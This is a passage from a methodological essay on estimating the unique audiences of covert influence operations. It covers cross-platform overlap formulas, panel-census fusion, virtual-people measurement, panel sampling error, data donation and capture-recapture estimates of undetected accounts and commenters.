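Privacy rules now prevent some platforms' advertising systems from following individual users, which puts those platforms in a position a little like the investigator's. Two LinkedIn researchers, Gao and Qiao (2025), studied one such system in *Reach Measurement, Optimization and Frequency Capping In Targeted Online Advertising Under k-Anonymity*. It puts each user in a group and reveals only which group an advert view came from. To estimate reach, they needed to know how a group's views divide among its members.

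If everyone in a group of 20 is equally likely to produce each view, the expected number of people reached is 20 × (1 − 0.95^*n*) after *n* views. This is the random-viewing model on a small scale. With 40 views it gives 17.4 people. Now suppose that two of the 20 produce 80% of the visits and the other 18 share the rest equally. The same 40 views would then reach only about 8.5 people, the two heavy users and six or seven of the others. (The visit shares are invented.)

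Gao and Qiao tested this on ten real advertising campaigns, with users assigned at random to groups of 20, and compared the estimates from four methods with the true reach. Counting every group as one person underestimates reach. Counting every view as a new person overestimates it, and assuming that all members of a group visited equally often also consistently overestimated it. The most accurate method used the actual visit frequencies of each group's members, without linking any frequency to a particular user.

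Assuming equal frequency overestimates reach whenever users' frequencies differ, because an equal split of a given number of views always gives the highest expected reach. Even random assignment to groups of 20 left enough inequality for this error to show up in real campaigns. Gao and Qiao took the frequencies from the same dataset and so ignored any error in estimating them, which gave the winning method an advantage it wouldn't have in daily use. They expect a platform could forecast the frequencies reasonably well from users' past visits.

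More accurate frequencies also made the advertising more efficient. Gao and Qiao replayed the auctions with each method and compared the reach per dollar with what the platform achieved when it could identify every user. The equal-frequency method achieved 87% of that reach per dollar, and the method with actual frequencies achieved 94%.

A platform that exposes an influence operation could publish the same kind of information without identifying anyone, by reporting only how many accounts saw exactly one of the operation's posts, how many saw two, how many saw three to five, and so on. Outsiders could then fit a model to the whole distribution instead of a single total, and after enough takedowns they would know which values of *k* are typical for each kind of campaign.

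## Counting people once across several platforms

In October 2023 a covert advertising campaign began pushing anti-Muslim, anti-migrant and anti-Qatar material in 30 countries, and three years later it was still buying adverts. The material included AI-generated images and parody songs. In *Manufacturing the “Great Replacement”*, Jones and Dsouza (2026) put the campaign at 533 million recorded "exposures", or 831 million with a projection for adverts they could not get from the archives.

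Neither total is a number of people, and Jones and Dsouza say openly what the 533 million contains: impressions from a commercial tracker, reach figures from platforms, and video views. They list these parts:

| Part of the campaign | Figure | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| 17 pages covered by the tracker AdClarity | 262 million | Impressions |
| 189 YouTube videos | 132 million | Public views |
| 1,473 Facebook adverts | 94.7 million | Reach |
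| 359 TikTok adverts | 72.2 million | Reach |
| 105 videos on one TikTok account | 5.6 million | Views |

The parts add up to 566.5 million, not 533 million. Jones and Dsouza may have left out adverts that appear in both the tracker and the archive to avoid counting the same showings twice.

The reach figures probably don't count each person only once either. The Facebook figure averages about 64,000 accounts per advert and looks like a sum over all 1,473 adverts.

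Jones (2026), announcing the findings on Bluesky, reported 154 million recorded exposures for the United Kingdom, more than two for each of its roughly 69 million residents. Jones also ranked the campaign above the Shor network in Moldova, at 155 million, but warned that platforms count audiences differently. Moldova has about 2.4 million residents, so if most of the Shor network's audience lived there, the network had a far larger presence in Moldova than this campaign had in any of its 30 countries.

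### Limits that hold without further data

Suppose an analyst knows how many different people an operation reached on each platform, but not how many saw it on more than one. The limits for several adverts on one platform apply here too, and the audience can't exceed the universe either:

**largest single audience ≤ combined audience ≤ the sum of the audiences or the universe, whichever is smaller**

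If an operation reached 3 million people on Facebook, 2 million on TikTok and 1 million on X in a country of 5 million adults, it reached between 3 million and 5 million different people.

These limits are close together when one platform dominates. Appel and colleagues report the Facebook and Instagram audiences of the 49 deceptive networks separately, at 36.79 million and 2.98 million. The combined audience must be between 36.8 million and 39.8 million accounts, so the overlap hardly affects the total. Overlap matters most when the audiences are of similar size. Four platforms with a million viewers each could have reached anywhere from one million to four million people.

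For the campaign that Jones and Dsouza studied, the lower and upper limits differ by a factor of more than 2,000, which makes them almost useless. The lower limit is 201,000. The 359 TikTok adverts reached that many accounts each on average, so at least one must have reached that many, and the published figures can't rule out the very unlikely case that all the others reached only the same accounts. For the upper limit, the campaign can't have reached more people in the United Kingdom than the 69 million who live there, which removes 85 million from the 533 million and leaves 448 million.

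Capping each country's estimate at its population and then adding the countries is reasonably safe, because few people see adverts aimed at two countries. Audiences also tend to divide by language. *Mapping an audience centric World Wide Web* (Taneja, 2016) connected two websites if they shared an audience, and found that the 1,000 most popular sites clustered by language and geography much more than their hyperlinks did. Overlap is mainly a problem within a country, where the same people use several platforms.

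### The independence formula

An analyst who wants a single number instead of a range often assumes that seeing a campaign on one platform doesn't change a person's chance of seeing it on another. The chance of missing the campaign everywhere is then the product of the chances of missing it on each platform, which gives what media planners call the Sainsbury formula:

**combined reach = 1 − (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)**

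Each *r* is the share of the universe reached on one platform. If three platforms reached 30%, 20% and 10% of a country's adults, the combined reach is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 49.6%, whereas adding the shares gives 60%. All the shares must refer to the same universe. Ten percent of X users and ten percent of Facebook users are different numbers of people, so both figures must first be converted to shares of the country's adults.

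Appel and colleagues use Meta's records to give the separate and combined audiences for several groups of accounts, which makes it possible to test the formula. Rally Forge reached 1.27 million Facebook users directly and 13.0 million through reshares. If the two audiences were independent, about 66,000 of the roughly 251.5 million active users would have seen its posts both ways (1.27 million × 13.0 million ÷ 251.5 million). The actual number was 877,231, about 13 times as many.

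The table adds two more tests, with audiences given in millions of Facebook users. The first combines the audience of the 13 networks that had a strategic goal with the audience of the 36 run for money. The second combines the separate audiences of those 36 networks.

| Audiences joined | Sum | Independence formula | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rally Forge, direct and indirect | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.4 | +6% |
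| Strategic and profit-seeking networks | 43.0 | 41.3 | 36.8 | +12% |
| The 36 profit-seeking networks | 36.0 | 33.9 | 27.7 | +23% |

The formula overestimated the total each time, and the error was largest when it combined the most audiences. It was barely more accurate than adding the audiences together. For Rally Forge, the error in the total is small only because the direct audience was so small. Even if all 1.27 million direct viewers had also seen reshares, the total would still have been at least 13.0 million.

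The independence assumption fails here because the networks' viewers were not typical Facebook users, and the traits that led them to one deceptive post also made them more likely to see others.

All three tests took place inside one platform, and overlap between platforms could behave differently. People who are online all day probably use several platforms, which raises overlap. But age groups prefer different platforms, and time spent on TikTok leaves less time for Facebook, both of which lower overlap. If an operation reached mostly retired people on Facebook and mostly teenagers on TikTok, the independence formula would underestimate the combined audience.

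A more transparent way to handle two platforms is to state what fraction of the smaller audience also belongs to the larger one:

**combined audience = larger audience + smaller audience × (1 − shared fraction)**

The shared fraction was 69% for Rally Forge's direct audience and about 41% for the viewers of the strategic networks. Under independence, it would have been 5% and 11%, respectively. An analyst with no better information could try values from the independence figure up to 100% and report how much the estimate changes.

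### Using the overlaps that somebody has measured

An analyst may know some overlaps between platforms' audiences but not others. For instance, a company that owns two platforms might disclose how many people an operation reached on at least one of them, but have no data on a rival's users. Advertisers have the same difficulty, because the number of platform combinations roughly doubles with each added platform, reaching 31 with five.

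*Subset-Reach Estimation in Cross-Media Measurement* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a Google paper, shows how much can be inferred about publishers' combined reach from partial information. In one example, three publishers, here called A, B and C, each reached 3,000 people. All three together reached 7,000, and B and C together reached 5,000. The number of people A and C reached together is unknown.

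The simple limits put the combined audience of A and C between 3,000 and 6,000 people. But B and C together reached 5,000 people and A added only 2,000 more, so 1,000 of A's audience also saw the campaign on B or C. At most 1,000 people therefore saw it on both A and C, which means the two together reached between 5,000 and 6,000. One measured overlap and one total have narrowed the range from 3,000 people to 1,000.

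Doing this by hand for six platforms would be tedious, so Wang and colleagues use linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value that a set of constraints allows. They divide the universe into regions such as "A only", "A and C but not B" and "none". No region can contain a negative number of people, and the regions within each measured audience must add up to its total. The program then finds the smallest and largest possible values of the missing audience. It can also detect contradictions among the published figures, which would be useful to an investigator whose numbers come from several companies.

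Their other method gives a single estimate. It divides people into segments in which each platform has either a high or a low chance of reaching them, assumes independence only within each segment, and chooses the size of the segments to fit the known totals. This allows for the heavy users who spoil the Sainsbury formula. Suppose a fifth of the population has a 50% chance of seeing a campaign on each of two platforms, and everyone else has a 5% chance. Each platform reaches 14% of people. The Sainsbury formula gives a combined reach of 26.0%, but working it out segment by segment gives 22.8%, because most of the overlap is among the heavy users. (These figures are invented.)

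Wang and colleagues tested their methods on synthetic data, so the methods' accuracy on real audiences is less certain. Both methods also need at least the reach of each platform and the combined reach of all platforms. For an influence operation, the combined reach is usually what needs to be estimated.

### Panel–census fusion, step by step

Audience-measurement companies measure the overlap between platforms' audiences by tracking a sample of people. The cleanest method is the one described in *Single-source panel* (Rijo, 2026), a panel that records the same people's use of several media, so companies don't have to model the overlap. But panels are expensive, and few are big enough to measure anything but popular content. Companies therefore use panel–census fusion, which combines panels with census data, the complete machine counts of views or devices that contain little or no information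 about people.

First the company recruits a panel and weights it. If 1 person in 1,000 joins at random, each panelist represents 1,000 people. Real panels are never random, so the company adjusts the weights until the weighted panel matches the population on traits such as age, sex and income.

The survey participants in Meta's election study show how large the adjustment can be. Only 7.0% were 65 or over, compared with 13.3% of active Facebook users. If the 72,962 participants had to represent 251.5 million accounts, each would stand for about 3,450 on average, but a participant aged 65 or over would have to stand for about 6,550. One older participant who saw a rare post would then add about 6,550 viewers to the estimate. These figures are a rough illustration because some participants came from Instagram.

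Next the company collects its complete counts. *Scalable Panel Fusion Using Distributed Min Cost Flow* (Shinde, Deitrick and colleagues, 2019) describes how the American company Comscore does this. Websites, apps and advertisers install Comscore's tags, small pieces of code that report each visit, and in 2019 these recorded more than 50 billion events a day. Comscore grouped the events into over 30 million inferred panelists. It had detailed data on these panelists, but only for their activity on tagged sites. Comscore also had about a million recruited panelists whose monitoring software recorded everything they did online.

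The third step, fusion, joins the two sets of records. Shinde and colleagues treat it as a transport problem, like supplying shops from warehouses at the lowest cost. The weights of one panel are the supply, the weights of the other are the demand, and the cost of joining two records grows with the difference between them:

**minimise the sum of c(i,j) × x(i,j)**

*x(i,j)* is the weight that recruited panelist *i* shares with census record *j*, and *c(i,j)* is the penalty for joining them. The weight shared by each record must add up to exactly that record's own weight. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences in the time the two spent on each kind of content, and it is infinite, or at least very high, if their demographic details differ.

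Here is a small example with invented numbers. Ana has a weight of 300 and spends 10 minutes a day on social media. Ben has a weight of 200 and spends 60 minutes. On the census side, record P has a weight of 250 and spends 15 minutes, and record Q has a weight of 250 and spends 50 minutes. All four have the same age and sex. The closest overall match joins 250 of Ana's weight to P, her remaining 50 to Q, and all of Ben's 200 to Q. This splits Ana into two fused people, which Shinde and colleagues call node splitting.

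Suppose Ben saw a campaign on the first platform and record Q saw it on the second. In the fused data, 200 people saw it on both platforms, 50 saw it only on the second and 250 saw it on neither. The combined audience is 250 of the 500 people, whereas the independence formula would give 350.

For personal computers alone, Comscore had 8.76 million census records and 458,017 recruited panelists, or about four trillion possible pairs. Shinde and colleagues avoided examining them all by first joining only records that agreed on seven demographic details, then dropping one detail at a time for the records left over. The first round matched 80% of the census records and 67% of the recruited panelists. In a trial on 1% of the data, this shortcut took 20 minutes instead of two and a half hours, but the total mismatch penalty was 2.37 times higher. With both methods, more than 40% of the matched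 weight joined records with different demographic details.

The fourth step corrects for devices. Census data count machines, browsers or accounts, and one person may use several while a family may share one. The panel supplies both averages:

**people = devices × people per device ÷ devices per person**

If 1,000 devices opened a page, and on average each device had 1.2 users and each person used 1.6 devices, then 750 people opened it. The averages have to come from people who saw the content in question, because those who see a post on both their phone and the family computer are likely to be heavier users than the rest of the panel.

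Finally, the company adds up the weights of all fused records with at least one exposure on any platform. It counts each record once, even if the record has exposures on several platforms, so the total is an estimate of the number of unique people reached.

### How good the matches are

Shinde and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of ground truth makes validation difficult. Their main test fused the recruited panel with itself, and 99.37% of panelists were joined to themselves. This shows that the algorithm finds a perfect match when one exists, but not that Ben resembles the real person behind record Q, because in practice no perfect match exists. They also report that fused results agree well with panelists whom Comscore observed on several platforms. This test is more relevant, but they give no figures for it.

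Fusion has a more serious problem with political content. It assumes that once two records match on demographics and browsing time, whether one person saw a campaign on platform A is unrelated to whether the other saw it on platform B. This may do little harm when measuring washing powder ads, but exposure to an influence operation depends heavily on people's political interest, what their friends reshare, and whether they already follow untrustworthy sources, none of which appear in Comscore's demographic details or browsing categories.

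Suppose that 10% of men aged 50 to 54 saw a campaign on each of two platforms, and that they were the same men. Matching that ignores their politics would pair them almost at random, giving an overlap of 1% and a combined reach of 19% instead of 10%. Adding political interest to the matching details would fix part of this, provided that the census data included it.

### Virtual people

Google's "virtual people" method does the same without joining any real records. Google creates an imaginary population with the same size and mix of ages and sexes as the population being measured. A fixed rule then assigns each advert view to one of these virtual people, using whatever is known about the device or account. Reach is the number of virtual people assigned at least one view.

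The rule must assign views in a way that produces the right amount of repetition, and a panel provides that information. In the device example above, the panel said that 1,000 devices belonged to 750 people. If the rule scatters the devices at random over a pool of 1,650 virtual people, some get two devices and many get none, and about 750 get at least one:

**1,650 × (1 − e^(−1,000/1,650)) ≈ 750**

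With a pool of 10,000 the estimate would be about 950 people, and with a pool of 1,000 about 630. The method therefore uses the panel data to set the pool size. Realistic versions use several pools with different levels of activity because some people view more than others, which is also why models of broadcast audiences need a measure of unequal viewing.

Virtual people do not correspond to real ones, so only the totals are meaningful. If two platforms use the same assignment rule, each can list the virtual people it reached, and merging the lists removes duplicates without either platform revealing a user. The merged total is right only if the rule assigns a real person to the same virtual person on both platforms often enough. If the rule uses only age and region, the estimated overlap moves towards what it would be if the two audiences were independent, which leads to the errors already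 seen in the Rally Forge case.

### The industry's systems in 2026

Advertisers have been trying to build shared systems of this kind for years, and some now work. The most advanced is Origin, which belongs to ISBA, the trade body for British advertisers. VideoWeek (2025) reports that its development began in 2019 as the British version of a framework from the World Federation of Advertisers, which adopted the virtual-people approach. More than thirty of the UK's largest advertisers took part in trials, according to ISBA's *Origin announces completion of its Beta trial and begins Expanded Availability rollout*.

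When Origin opened to other advertisers in July 2025, it reported unique reach and frequency only for YouTube and ordinary television. According to its December 2025 slides, Origin covered 70% of British advertising spending and projected more than 90% from 2026 (Origin, 2025). These percentages don't measure how much political content Origin covers. By August 2026, almost 70 organisations supported the programme, and the measurement company Fifty5Blue was negotiating to invest in it (Advanced Television, *Fifty5Blue in talks to invest in Origin*, 2026).

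The Media Leader reports that Origin has no default definition of an exposure, and that users can apply the Media Rating Council's viewability standard or another filter. The same campaign can therefore have several unique audience figures, one for each definition. Deduplication doesn't remove the differences between platforms' counting rules, so somebody still has to choose one rule and apply it to every platform.

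The American counterpart is Aquila, a service of the Association of National Advertisers. It covers ordinary television, internet-connected television and online video, and MediaPost's *Aquila Poised To Cross Even More Media* (2026) reports plans to add every other format. Nielsen announced in October 2026 that it would launch cross-screen measurement of programmes and other content in early 2027. Such content is closer to what an influence operation produces, since most of its posts are not adverts, but Nielsen intends the service for studios, distributors, creators and others measuring their own content.

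Origin and Aquila report to advertisers on their own campaigns, so the operators of a covert campaign could look it up but an investigator could not. However, the covert campaign that Jones and Dsouza documented consisted mostly of paid adverts, which these systems measure. If the platforms ran the known adverts through a shared system at a regulator's request, they could replace the figure of 154 million British exposures with an estimate of how many British people saw the adverts. The obstacles look more legal and commercial than statistical.

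### Panels and rare exposures

Most influence operations reach too few people to show up reliably in the panels that fusion relies on. In a random panel of 20,000, about 20 people would have seen something that reached 0.1% of the population. The 95% margin of error would be roughly 1.96 ÷ √20, or 44% of the estimate either way. In a country with 50 million adults, the estimate would be 50,000 people, give or take 22,000.

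| Share of the population reached | Panelists expected to have seen it | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,000 | ±4% |
| 1% | 200 | ±14% |
| 0.1% | 20 | ±44% |
| 0.01% | 2 | More than ±100% |

The margin of error depends almost entirely on the number of exposed panelists. The panel would need about 384,000 members to bring the margin down to 10% for something that reached 0.1% of people. Unequal weights widen the margin. If they halve the effective sample size, the 44% margin becomes 62%.

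Even fewer panelists will have seen a campaign on two platforms. If 20 panelists saw it on one platform and 30% of them also saw it on another, the estimate of the overlap depends on six people and has a margin of error of about 80%. If the campaign consists of hundreds of AI-made videos with tiny audiences, too few panelists will have seen any one video for a usable estimate, so the analyst has to pool all the known videos.

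A panel is much better at disproving large claims. If none of 20,000 random panelists saw an operation's content, its reach was almost certainly below 0.015% (3 ÷ 20,000), or 7,500 people in a country of 50 million adults. An operation that reached a tenth of British adults would have reached about 2,000 of the panelists. So a panel would work well for a campaign with a claimed 154 million British exposures.

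Meta's election study had a bigger panel than most and the platform's own logs for each member. To study a network's effects, Appel and colleagues required that at least 500 of the 72,962 participants had seen it in the 41 days before the election. Even with this panel, only two of the 49 networks met that threshold. Rally Forge, the largest network, did not, possibly because much of its activity came earlier.

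Those participants also show that a large panel can produce a badly wrong estimate. In one analysis of about 30,000 of them, 3,761 (about 12.5%) had seen posts from the Kosovo network that hacked a comedy page. Among all active users, 4.2% had seen the network's posts, over a period more than five times as long. An analyst who applied the panel's unweighted rate to the whole country would have overestimated the network's reach threefold, even though the sampling error was only 3%.

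The likely reason is that Meta recruited people through a message at the top of the feed, which frequent users are more likely to see. Frequent users also saw more from the networks. Weighting by time spent on Facebook would probably correct much of this, but weighting by age and sex alone would not. For an influence operation, selection bias in the panel can be larger than sampling error.

Recruiting more of the people who are likely to have seen the content can reduce some of the sampling error, and Appel and colleagues suggest doing so in future studies of effects. Suppose that a campaign was seen by 80 in every 10,000 people in a high-risk tenth of the population and by 2 in every 10,000 of the rest. Drawing half of a 20,000-person panel from the high-risk tenth would lower the margin of error from about 44% to about 31%. The improvement is modest because the estimate for the other 45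 million people still depends on about two panelists who saw the campaign.

### The missing census side

Comscore has complete counts because publishers install its tags to show advertisers their audiences. A fake news site run by an influence operation will carry no tag unless its operators want advertising money badly enough to join a measurement scheme. Comscore's panelists, who have monitoring software installed, may still record a few visits to the site, but there will be no complete count to combine them with.

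Social media platforms hold the complete counts, but their public view counters show only a total, with no devices, accounts or demographic details. A fusion algorithm needs records it can join, which a total doesn't provide. At best, an outsider can use the total as a constraint. If a panel suggests a video got 400,000 views and the public counter shows a million, the analyst can scale the panel's views up to match, as long as bots and differing definitions of a view don't explain the gap.

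That scaling needs care because reach doesn't grow in proportion to views. The panel's reach estimate needs no correction if the panel missed only repeat views by people it had already counted. But if it missed whole groups of viewers, such as people outside the country, its reach estimate is too low, as is its view count.

### Research panels and data donation

Academics have built their own panels to avoid relying on the platforms for data, but these are usually too small to detect rare exposures. If the Russian accounts that Eady and colleagues studied had reached 0.1% of Twitter users, only one or two of the 1,496 respondents would have seen them.

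Data donation is a newer alternative. People in the European Union have a legal right to a copy of the personal data a company holds on them, and several platforms let users download it. Researchers ask volunteers to request their files and share the relevant parts, usually after software on the volunteer's own computer has removed the rest. A YouTube or TikTok viewing history lists each video a person watched and when, so researchers can check it against a list of an operation's known videos. They can do this even for an operation discovered after the viewing took place, as far back as the history goes.

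Data donation is well suited to measuring overlap because one person can donate files from several platforms. The donors form a small single-source panel, so researchers don't have to match accounts across platforms or guess whether two belong to the same person.

Data donation has the same drawbacks as any panel, but they are more severe. Downloading and donating a file is a nuisance, and many people who agree to do it never finish. Those who do are probably more comfortable with technology and more trusting of researchers than the average viewer of covert propaganda. Histories are also incomplete. People can switch them off or delete them, and a file that lists videos watched may not list the posts someone scrolled past, which X and Facebook count as views. With 2,000 donors, an operation that reached 5% of people would appear in about 100 files, giving a margin of error of 19% of the estimate,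 while one that reached 0.1% would appear in about two.

A small panel can still be useful if the analyst uses it only to estimate how much the platforms' audiences overlap. Suppose two platforms disclose that an operation reached 1 million people on one and 500,000 on the other. The combined audience is between 1 million and 1.5 million. If 20 of the panel's donors saw the operation on the smaller platform, and 8 of them also saw it on the larger one, the estimated overlap is 40% of the smaller audience, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 64%. The estimated combined audience is then 1 million + 500,000 × 0.6 = 1.3 million, with an interval from 1.18 million to 1.40 million, which is less than half as wide as the original range.

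This method works because the platforms supply the audience sizes and the panel supplies only the fraction of the audience that the platforms share, so it matters less if donors differ from other people in how likely they were to see the operation. But if donors use more platforms than other people, the shared fraction would be too high and the combined audience too low. Researchers can check for this by asking a random sample of people which platforms they use, and correct for it by weighting the donors to match.

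## Estimating the unseen audience with capture-recapture

Panels and reach models start from posts that somebody has already found. An influence operation also has accounts that nobody has found, and the number of people who saw only those accounts' posts is the last quantity needed to get from views to people. Ecologists have a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, since they can't see most of them. They take two catches and base the estimate on how many fish appear in both.

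A biologist nets 400 fish, marks them and puts them back. A few days later the biologist nets 300 fish and finds marks on 120 of them, or 40%. If that catch is typical, about 40% of all the fish in the lake carry marks. The biologist marked 400, so the lake holds about 400 ÷ 0.4 = 1,000 fish. With n₁ animals in the first sample, n₂ in the second and m in both:

**N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m**

This is the Lincoln–Petersen estimator, though the idea is much older than its name. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Binette and Steorts, 2021) traces it to John Graunt's estimate of London's population in 1661.

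The formula tends to give answers that are too high when few animals turn up twice, and no answer at all when none do. Chapman's version fixes both problems:

**N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1**

For the lake, the Chapman estimator gives 997, with a 95% interval of about 880 to 1,110. The correction matters more for small samples. If the two catches are 40 and 30 fish, with three fish in both, Lincoln–Petersen gives 400 and Chapman gives 317. With four fish in both, the estimates fall to 300 and 253.

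Both formulas need the same conditions. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, a French study that applied Chapman's method to two medical databases, sets them out for human cases. The population must be closed, with nobody joining or leaving between the samples. Everyone must have the same chance of appearing in a sample, and appearing in one must not change the chance of appearing in the other. The analyst must recognise every individual who appears twice, and every case must be real.

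### An operation's undetected accounts

Using the method to count the accounts in an influence operation is a proposal rather than an established practice. Suppose two teams search separately for accounts belonging to the same operation. One finds 400, the other finds 300, and 120 accounts are on both lists. The estimate is 1,000 accounts, as with the fish. The teams have found 580 different accounts between them, so about 420 have not been found.

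Now suppose the teams shared leads, and 200 accounts are on both lists. The estimate falls to 400 × 300 ÷ 200 = 600. The teams have found 500 accounts and would conclude they had missed only 100, although the operation is no smaller than before.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when a clinic and a court refer people to each other. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compare it to setting aside some fish from the first net and counting them in the second catch. Counting those fish again doesn't help estimate how many fish are in the lake.

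The second team can correct the estimate if it recorded which accounts came from tips. If 133 of the 200 shared accounts were tips that arrived after the team had finished its own search, it can drop them. That leaves 167 accounts on its list, 67 of which are also on the first team's list, and the estimate returns to 400 × 167 ÷ 67, or about 1,000.

Shared leads are only one way to get the wrong answer. In each row of this table, the operation really has 1,000 active accounts. (The figures are invented.)

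| What happens | Lists | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The teams search independently | 400 and 300 | 120 | 1,000 |
| The teams share leads | 400 and 300 | 200 | 600 |
| The teams divide the work by language | 400 and 300 | 40 | 3,000 |
| 20 shared accounts change their names, and nobody matches them | 400 and 300 | 100 | 1,200 |
| The operators replace half the accounts between the searches | 400 and 300 | 60 | 2,000 |
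| 300 accounts are conspicuous and 700 are discreet | 310 and 310 | 199 | 483 |

In the last row, each team finds 80% of the conspicuous accounts and 10% of the discreet ones. Both teams find mostly the same conspicuous accounts, so the overlap is large and the estimate is less than half the true number. This is probably the usual situation, because investigators tend to start from viral posts and use similar tools, and an AI-run account that never copies another account's text is easy for both teams to miss. The same error occurs in ecology, where *Probit models for capture-recapture data subject to imperfect detection* (2014) names differences between individuals as a common cause of estimates that are too low.

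Account replacement is also a realistic worry, as DFRLab found with the YouTube war channels. An estimate of 2,000 is too high even as a count of every account that ever existed, which would be 1,500.

Mistaken accusations also inflate the estimate. If a tenth of each original list were innocent people, none of them on both lists, the corrected estimate would be 360 × 270 ÷ 120 = 810 accounts.

Only one of the two lists has to give every account an equal chance of being included. If the second team drew a random 30% of the operation's accounts, it would pick up about 30% of the first team's list, however skewed that list was. Hand-checking a random sample of accounts that post about a topic would therefore produce a better second list than another search that starts from the same viral posts.

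*TROLLMAGNIFIER* (2021) presents a tool for finding state-sponsored trolls on Reddit. The researchers checked 20 random accounts that the tool had cleared. One of two reviewers thought two of the accounts were trolls, so the researchers put the false negative rate at 10%. They call this an upper bound because inflammatory posts don't prove that somebody is a troll.

That 10% is the share of cleared accounts that are trolls, which can be very different from the false negative rate, the share of trolls that the tool clears. If the tool had correctly flagged 1,000 trolls, and 10% of the 10,000 accounts it cleared were also trolls, it would have missed 1,000 of 2,000 trolls, a false negative rate of 50%. Finding two trolls among 20 cleared accounts is also consistent with a true share anywhere from about 1% to 32%. Still, a random check of a few hundred cleared accounts would give a usable estimate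 without the assumption that two teams worked independently.

Even a good estimate of the number of missing accounts doesn't show how many people they reached. The 420 accounts that neither team found probably had fewer viewers each than the 580 that were found, since accounts with large audiences are more likely to be noticed. Multiplying the known audience by 1,000 ÷ 580 would therefore usually overstate the total audience. It seems safer to assume that each missing account had the typical audience of the accounts that only one team found, because those are the most similar accounts for which the analyst has data. Two lists of one operation's accounts also provide no information about a separate operation that nobody noticed, such as any network that Meta missed in 2020.

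### Three or more lists

With three lists, an analyst can see which pairs of teams have lists that overlap more than the others and try to correct for it. Each account falls into one of eight groups: on all three lists, on one of the three pairs, on a single list, or on none. The analyst knows the sizes of the first seven groups and wants to estimate the size of the eighth.

The usual tool is a log-linear model, which writes the logarithm of each group's expected size as a sum of terms:

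**log(size) = base + terms for single lists + terms for pairs of lists + a three-way term**

A pair's term is positive when accounts on one list are especially likely to be on the other. There are eight possible terms (one base, three single, three pair and one three-way) but only seven known numbers, so the analyst has to assume that at least one term is zero. The convention is to drop the three-way term. If A, B and C are the lists, this gives:

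**unseen = (all three × A only × B only × C only) ÷ (A and B only × A and C only × B and C only)**

Jones and colleagues tried this on English data about people with drug problems in 2009–10. The lists recorded treatment, probation and arrest for possession, and 192,551 people were on at least one. The table gives the results under the conventional assumption and three alternatives.

| Assumption | Unseen people | Total |
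|---|---|---|
| No three-way term | 734,500 | 927,000 |
| Arrest and probation are unrelated among people not in treatment | 180,600 | 373,200 |
| Treatment and probation are unrelated among people not arrested | 95,400 | 288,000 |
| Treatment and arrest are unrelated among people not on probation | 211,500 | 404,000 |

All four models fit the data perfectly, because each has seven terms to match seven numbers. Experts considered the conventional model's estimate infeasible, because it would mean that 2.7% of adults aged 15 to 64 used heroin or crack cocaine. Adding a fourth list, of prisoners, produced an even less plausible best-fitting estimate of 1,614,000.

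Jones and colleagues show that referrals can cause this failure. If two lists each pass people on to a third, the three-way term is no longer zero, even when the lists would otherwise have been unrelated. The equivalent for influence operations is two research teams that each report accounts to a platform, whose list of removed accounts serves as the third source. An analyst who combined those three lists in the conventional way would wrongly assume that the three-way term is zero.

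Statisticians have argued about capture-recapture for nearly two centuries. Binette and Steorts recount that Adolphe Quetelet, who had promoted the method for censuses, abandoned it after de Keverberg questioned its assumptions. In 1999 Richard Cormack wrote that many epidemiological studies gave estimates "not scientifically justified by the underlying data", and supporters replied at length. Twenty years later, Whitehead and colleagues had almost the same argument with researchers who had used the method to count victims of modern slavery.

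In the best-known of those counts, the British Home Office estimated that there were between 10,000 and 13,000 victims in 2013, when various organisations had recorded 2,744 potential victims. Only 221 of the 2,744 were on more than one of the five lists that Binette and Steorts used. When they reanalysed the data with a similar model, their interval was 10,000 to 15,000. A very slightly stricter threshold for including pair terms widened it to between 10,000 and 30,000.

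The critics are right on the main point, that the assumption linking observed people to unobserved ones can't be checked against the data, however well the model fits. Supporters can fairly answer that surveys rarely reach these people and that the raw count of 2,744 is surely too low.

Investigators of influence operations have one advantage over people who count trafficking victims because they can plan their searches. Binette and Steorts observe that many of the ecological models depend on experimental control that studies of slavery lack. Two teams can agree on what counts as an account in the operation, then search without communicating until both have finished.

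The teams can also test the method on subsets of the data whose true size is known, a check that Hook and Regal devised and Binette and Steorts use. Suppose a platform removes 800 accounts that it found on its own. If one team had already found 320 of them and another 240, with 96 in common, the estimate is 320 × 240 ÷ 96 = 800, which is correct. If they had 160 in common, the estimate would be only 480, and the teams would know that their searches were too similar.

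### People who comment or share

The same approach can estimate how many members of the public an operation has engaged. Each post is a sampling occasion, like one night of netting, and the people who comment on it or share it are the catch. Someone who comments on three of the operation's posts has been caught three times.

Anne Chao published the standard estimator for such data in 1987. S is the number of different accounts seen at least once, f₁ is the number seen exactly once, and f₂ is the number seen exactly twice:

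**N = S + f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)**

Suppose 4,000 accounts commented on an operation's posts, of which 3,000 commented once and 600 twice. The estimate is 4,000 + 9,000,000 ÷ 1,200 = 11,500 people, including 7,500 who never commented on the sampled posts. When far more people appear once than twice, most of them must have had a small chance of appearing at all, so many others with the same small chance will be missing from the sample.

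*A covariate adjustment for zero-truncated approaches* (2009) explains why the formula gives a lower bound. If everyone comments at random at the same average rate λ, the chances of seeing a person zero times, once and twice are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ) ÷ 2. The square of the second equals twice the product of the other two, so the number of unseen people is f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂). If rates differ from person to person, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products, implies that the true number is at least that large.

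The true number of people can be much larger than Chao's formula estimates if some comment more often than others. In a group of 10,000, for example, 1,000 people might average one comment each over the campaign and the other 9,000 a tenth of a comment. About 1,490 of them will comment at least once, and the formula will give a total of about 4,600, less than half the true number. If the analyst can tell the two groups apart and apply the formula to each, the estimates add up to 10,000. *Performance of capture-recapture population size estimators under covariate information* (2023) describes a generalised version of the formula that adjusts for such differences by regression. For commenters, the adjustment could use language or the age of the account.

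Bots can invalidate the bound. If 500 of the 3,000 accounts seen once are bots, S falls to 3,500 and f₁ to 2,500, and the estimate is about 8,700. Removing those 500 accounts lowers the estimate by 2,800, more than three times the sampling margin of about 800 either way. An operator who uses a new account for each fake comment will therefore make the public response look much bigger than it is.

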